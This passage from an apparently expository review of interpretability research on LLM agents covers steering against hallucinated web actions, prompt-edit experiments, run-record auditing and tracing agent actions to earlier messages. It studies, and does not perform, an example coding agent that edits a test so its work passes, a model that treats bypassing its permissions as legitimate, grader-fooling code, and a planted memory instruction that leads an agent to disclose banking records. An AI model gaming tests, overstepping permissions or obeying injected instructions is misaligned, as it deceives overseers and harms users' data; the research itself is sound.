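h ← h + α · v

Here h is the residual stream at one layer and token, v is a direction of length 1 that points towards "valid", and α is the steering strength. Steering worked best at layer 17, at the token where the model starts to specify a page element. Steering with α at 40 corrected 85 per cent of hallucinations and spoiled 7 per cent of valid actions. Raising α to 80 corrected no hallucinations and spoiled 97 per cent of valid actions. A direction found by a probe can therefore control the behaviour, but only within a range of strengths.

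The 85 per cent for steering and the 8.9 per cent for components are not directly comparable. The reported percentages imply that the steering test used about 41 hallucinated actions and the component test about 528. Steering also acted a few tokens earlier. At the same token as the component test, it corrected at most 46 per cent of hallucinated actions while spoiling at least 10 per cent of valid ones. That 46 per cent is still about five times the share corrected by the best combination of components.

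The researchers next presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, a common data format. The steering direction learned from the original format corrected 58 per cent of hallucinations, down from 85. The new test seems to have included only about 31 hallucinations, so this drop of 27 percentage points has a margin of error of roughly 20. The drop still suggests that the direction depends partly on how the prompt lays out the actions, so calling it the "hallucination direction" would claim more than the evidence supports.

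A ready-made sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features provided no better name. The ten features that differed most between hallucinated and valid actions mostly promoted words with no clear relation to the mistake. Aghzal and colleagues suggest that features learned from ordinary text may miss concepts that matter when a model acts, such as keeping track of a goal.

### Which part of the prompt mattered

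They also tested which part of the prompt led the model to write "Search". Adding noise to the list of actions lowered the probability of "Search" from nearly 0.7 to about 0.33, while adding noise to the task description hardly changed it. This shows that the list mattered, but not which property of the list led the model to choose an action that was not on it. In the Eiffel Tower example, by contrast, the experimenter knows exactly which name to replace.

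The important part of the prompt also varied from step to step. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same page element earlier in the episode. When noise hid the list in these steps, the agent could copy the element from its record of earlier actions. A researcher who tested only the list would have concluded that the agent did not depend on it.

The researchers tried to make matched pairs of runs for activation patching by deleting the valid action the model had chosen and running the step again. The model hallucinated in only 38 per cent of cases and otherwise chose another valid action. At the next step, the model chose the same action in both runs only 28 per cent of the time, and the pages it had reached shared about half of their words. A difference in activations between the runs could therefore come from the deleted action, the new page or the different history.

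### Is the level wrong, or only the tools?

Aghzal and colleagues found no small set of responsible components and no fixed baseline for patching, so they conclude that neither localisability nor stationarity holds for their agent. They think the agent also violates temporal locality, the assumption that the network encodes a decision at the point where the mistake appears. Their position paper adds the closed-system assumption, which is that everything needed to explain the outcome is inside the model.

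These problems differ in how much they count against explaining agents by their circuits:

- The failure of localisability counts against small circuits. It does not count against explanations inside the network, since steering along one direction corrected most of the hallucinations. As with the Assistant Axis, a direction can control behaviour even when nobody knows which components produce it. The maze experiment also fits this pattern, because patching any single layer never changed the model's move.
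- The evidence on temporal locality comes from a single step. The probe read the end of the prompt, and the mistake appeared a few tokens later in the model's reply. Lindsey and colleagues found something similar in the rhyming poem, where an attribution graph traced the planned word back to the line break. Circuit methods can therefore handle at least some decisions that form early.
- The closed-system problem limits explanations of the model alone. The chaining view already includes the environment, so it can accept this point.
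- Stationarity is the most serious problem for patching, since after one step the paired runs were no longer comparable. Resampling, as in *Thought Branches*, does not need matched pairs, but it works on text and so does not identify circuits.

The study also used only one small model, and the researchers did not build attribution graphs for it. In their position paper, they use hallucinated actions as an example of a trajectory-level failure, but none of their tests shows that an earlier step caused one. The model may act as if every website has a search box. An engineer could check this by giving the model the same page and list at the first step and at the fifth, with different histories. If it named the missing search box equally often in both cases, the mistake would need no explanation above the level of a single step.

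On the position paper's project page, the researchers respond to the objection that existing tools would work on agents if people used them more carefully. They say the tools give only partial insights, and that realistic settings pose fundamental challenges that current methods cannot handle "(yet)". The "yet" limits the claim to current methods. The experiments support that limited claim, but they don't show that better methods at the same level would also fail. They also don't show that a goal or strategy would explain the hallucinations better than the components do, because nobody compared the two kinds of explanation.

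### Predicting the effect of an edit

Researchers can test an explanation by asking what it predicts about related inputs, without first agreeing on its level. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) calls this standard counterfactual simulatability, and the accompanying paper of the same title takes the idea from 2023 work by Yanda Chen and colleagues. In that paper, an "explanation" is a claim about behaviour that an experiment can test, rather than an account of what happens inside the network.

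Karvonen and colleagues built an automated system called CHIVE to produce and test such claims:

1. It runs a model 30 times on each prompt.
2. An AI investigator reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour.
3. The investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, runs the model again each time, and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A separate AI judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

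In one case, a version of Google's Gemma model made a mistake in some code, apparently because the parameter names misled it. If this explanation is right, renaming the parameters should make the mistake disappear. Karvonen and colleagues rely on the measured effects of such edits rather than on the explanations, because an AI wrote the explanations and many are probably incomplete or partly wrong. With 30 responses, an estimated rate has a margin of error of up to 18 percentage points, so the method is better at finding large effects than small ones.

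The coding agent's edit could go through the same process. Perhaps the agent changed the test because the test runner reported only "failed" and gave it nothing to learn from. If so, the agent should change fewer tests when the report includes the value the program returned. Or the agent may have concluded that the expected value was wrong. In that case, it should change fewer tests when the user's request confirms the expected value, whatever the report contains.

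### Three tools that didn't improve the predictions

Karvonen and colleagues used these measured effects to find out whether looking inside a model helps. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript, a description of the behaviour and a claim that a particular edit would change it, and asked for the probability that the claim was true. In some conditions it could also take five readings of the target model's activations with one of three tools:

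- an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations
- a natural-language autoencoder, which turns activations into a description in words
- a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into features.

None of the tools improved predictions over the transcript alone. This held for two target models and three families of predictor, and it also held when the researchers tried to get the predictors to use the tools better. They had chosen these tools because each had helped investigators in earlier tests on models with specially trained behaviours.

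The tools sometimes helped. On Gemma's coding mistake, the natural-language autoencoder's reading was that the model was probably generating a random whole number between the minimum and the maximum, which pointed the predictor towards the misleading names. But other readings missed the relevant information or misled the predictor, which cancelled out the gains. The readings usually included both the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, but these were already in the transcript. They almost never indicated whether one caused the other.

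Circuit tracing remains untested. All three tools read activations, whereas an attribution graph estimates how one feature affects another. That is the kind of information that was missing, so a graph might help more. But a graph describes one output on one prompt, and the prediction is about a prompt the model has not yet been run on, so someone would have to show that its connections still hold after the edit.

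Most of the behaviours were also simple, such as a mistake in code or an odd choice in a short story. Karvonen and colleagues note that more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have clearer representations inside the model. The experiments measure a response to a prompt, so they don't test explanations of how a long episode unfolds.

The researchers still think the tools are valuable because they give evidence about internal states that nothing else can provide. They conclude only that causal claims based on these readings are merely suggestive until an experiment confirms them. This applies to many claims about what a model believed. For example, Anthropic's published safety assessments of its models have included statements such as that a model saw bypassing its permissions as a legitimate strategy. That is reassuring only if the model would have respected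 the permissions had it not considered this legitimate. Similarly, if a tool's reading at step 14 indicates that the coding agent thinks the expected value is wrong, the engineer still has to find out whether the agent would leave the test alone if it thought the value was right.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained two Qwen models to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. Both became much better at judging whether removing a misleading hint would change an answer, even though the training data included no such hints. A system can therefore learn to make useful predictions about behaviour across different settings without explaining the mechanism.

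### Finding faults in the record of a run

Chaduvula and colleagues explain behaviour without examining the inside of the network. They began with a task that has a single output, sorting job advertisements into computing jobs and others. They used SHAP and LIME, two standard methods that score how much each word contributed to the result. For a simple classifier based on word counts, the ranking of words stayed much the same under small changes to the data, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 means an identical order. For a small neural network, the correlation was 0.61.

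They then examined two agents. One, based on OpenAI's o4-mini, completed 28 of 50 airline customer-service tasks. The other, based on GPT-4.1, completed 2 of 33 tasks that involved looking for information on the web. GPT-5 read the record of each run, without access to the outcome, and noted violations of six standards. One of these, state-tracking consistency, requires the agent to keep an accurate picture of the situation. An agent might violate it by acting as if a booking it had already changed were still the same.

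On the airline tasks, GPT-5 flagged inconsistent state tracking in 52.6 per cent of failed runs and 19.4 per cent of successful ones, a ratio of 2.7. These percentages correspond to 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, but elsewhere the paper reports 22 failures and 28 successes. With samples this small, the difference of 33 percentage points has a margin of error of about 26 points, and it was the largest difference among six standards. The web tasks did not show the same pattern, as the fault appeared in 45 per cent of failures and one of the two successes.

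Chaduvula and colleagues found that agents succeeded in 37.5 per cent of runs with inconsistent state tracking and 73.5 per cent of runs without it. They report that the fault reduces the probability of success by 49 per cent, but the data don't establish that it caused the difference. Harder tasks might make agents both track state inconsistently and fail. The researchers say that their approach supports mainly correlational conclusions.

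The standards locate faults and can suggest explanations. If GPT-5 notes that the coding agent misread the bug at step 3, the engineer knows where to look, which a success rate alone would not show. To show that the misreading explains the changed test, the engineer has to correct it in some runs and see whether the ending changes. Someone could test the airline agent in the same way, by inserting an accurate summary of the booking halfway through a run and measuring how many more tasks the agent completes.

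Chaduvula and colleagues reduced each airline run to six yes-or-no judgements, trained a simple model to predict success from them, and applied SHAP to that model. SHAP ranked the standards sensibly overall but could not locate the fault in a particular run, because the six judgements do not record where anything happened. The researchers never applied SHAP or LIME to the text an agent read before a particular action, so the results also don't support their conclusion that word-scoring methods fail on agents.

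### Tracing an action to an earlier message

In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) compare methods for finding the earlier message or tool result that led to an agent's action. They collected 1,351 runs that ended in normal progress on a task, an unsafe action or a refusal to do something unsafe. In each run, they labelled one earlier item as the main cause. In one run, this was an instruction stored in the agent's memory, which led it to disclose banking records. The main cause came two to four items before the action on average, and at most 23 items before it.

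They tested two methods, both of which use the probability p(y) that the model assigns to the action y. The incremental method reveals the record item by item and measures how much each new item c_i raises that probability:

score(c_i) = log p(y | c_1 … c_i) − log p(y | c_1 … c_(i−1))

The leave-one-out method starts from the full record and measures how much the probability falls when one item is missing:

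score(c_i) = log p(y | full record) − log p(y | record without c_i)

The second score is an average per token when the action has several tokens.

Neither the incremental method nor the leave-one-out method was reliably better at ranking the labelled cause first. The incremental method did so in 37 per cent of runs overall, with 62 per cent for normal actions, 34 per cent for unsafe ones and 15 per cent for refusals. The leave-one-out method did so for only 37 per cent of normal actions, but for about 60 per cent of unsafe actions in two of the three collections of runs.

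The incremental and leave-one-out methods can disagree when an agent repeats a statement. Suppose the coding agent writes "the program is correct" at step 5 and again at step 9. The probability that it edits the test is 0.02 if neither statement is in the model's context, and 0.30 if one or both are. The incremental method gives the first statement a score of log(0.30/0.02), or about 2.7, and the second a score of zero. The leave-one-out method gives both a score of zero, because removing either one leaves the other in place. The same problem occurred in practice with the web agent that copied a page element from its history when noise hid the list.

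Neither set of scores describes this situation well. The outcome depended on whether the context contained the claim at all, and an engineer could show this by removing both statements together. This supports the higher-level view on the modest point that the variable that matters can be a group of messages with the same meaning rather than any one message. It doesn't show that the variable has to be a goal or a strategy.

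The labels should also be treated with caution, because a method that disagrees with one may sometimes be right. An AI model proposed the labels, another reviewed them, and people checked the results, but no experiment confirmed that changing the labelled item would change the action. The labels also allow only one main cause per run. If the coding agent changed the test both because it had misread the bug and because the test runner's reports were unhelpful, the annotator would have to pick one.

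### Whether a system's failures reduce to its parts

Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* than any drawn from these experiments. They argue that agentic systems, by which they mainly mean groups of cooperating agents, have "emergent failure modes" that cannot be explained by adding together explanations of the components. These components are modules for perception, reasoning, memory and tool use, each much larger than a circuit. They support the claim with arguments rather than experiments.

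They first argue that explanations of different modules come in different forms. A map of important pixels and a log of tool calls share no common scale, so nobody can add them up to find which module was at fault. They add that a perception mistake at one step may affect reasoning two steps later, tool choice two steps after that, and the outcome three steps after that. Finally, a system that serves many users at once can produce thousands of partial explanations, and it may be hard to tell which belong to the request that failed.

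These difficulties don't show that reduction is impossible. An engineer can compare two modules that have no common scale by correcting each in turn and measuring how often the system succeeds. The delayed mistake is hard to explain from the last step alone, but Zhu and colleagues trace it from one module to the next, as the chaining view would. Better records would help separate different users' requests.

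The word "sum" also makes the claim easier to defend than it may seem. Suppose a system succeeds only if it reads a page correctly and then chooses the right tool. If the first step has probability 0.9 and the second then has probability 0.8, the system succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Zhu and colleagues are right that we can't divide the 0.72 into one share for reading and another for choosing, because neither module achieves anything without the other. But the two probabilities and the rule for combining them still determine the result. Explaining a system by its parts has always included explaining how the parts work together. Mechanists, for example, require the parts to be organised.

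The experiments support the claim that explanations of separate components have not yet been enough, which is weaker than a claim of irreducibility. Aghzal and colleagues found no small set of attention heads and MLPs behind their web agent's mistakes, and their paired runs soon stopped being comparable. To support irreducibility, researchers would need to understand the parts and their interactions well and still be unable to predict the system's failures, but they didn't understand the parts that well in any of these studies.

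The studies compare as follows:

| Study | What it tried to explain | Level | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aghzal and colleagues | Actions not on a web agent's list | Attention heads and MLPs | Strengthen or weaken components and count the actions corrected and spoiled |
| Aghzal and colleagues | The same actions | Directions in the residual stream | Predict the mistake in advance, steer against it and change the prompt's format |
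| Aghzal and colleagues | The same actions | Parts of the prompt | Add noise to a part, or delete the action the agent chose |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Unexpected responses to prompts | Details of the prompt | Edit the prompt and measure how often the behaviour occurs |
| Karvonen and colleagues | The same responses | Activations, read with three tools | Compare predictions made with the tools and from the transcript alone |
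| Chaduvula and colleagues | Success and failure on airline and web tasks | Faults in the record of a run | Compare failed and successful runs, with no intervention |
| Chen and colleagues | Normal actions, unsafe actions and refusals | Earlier messages and tool results | Compare two methods' rankings with a labelled cause |
| Zhu and colleagues | Failures of systems with many modules | The whole system | Argument only |
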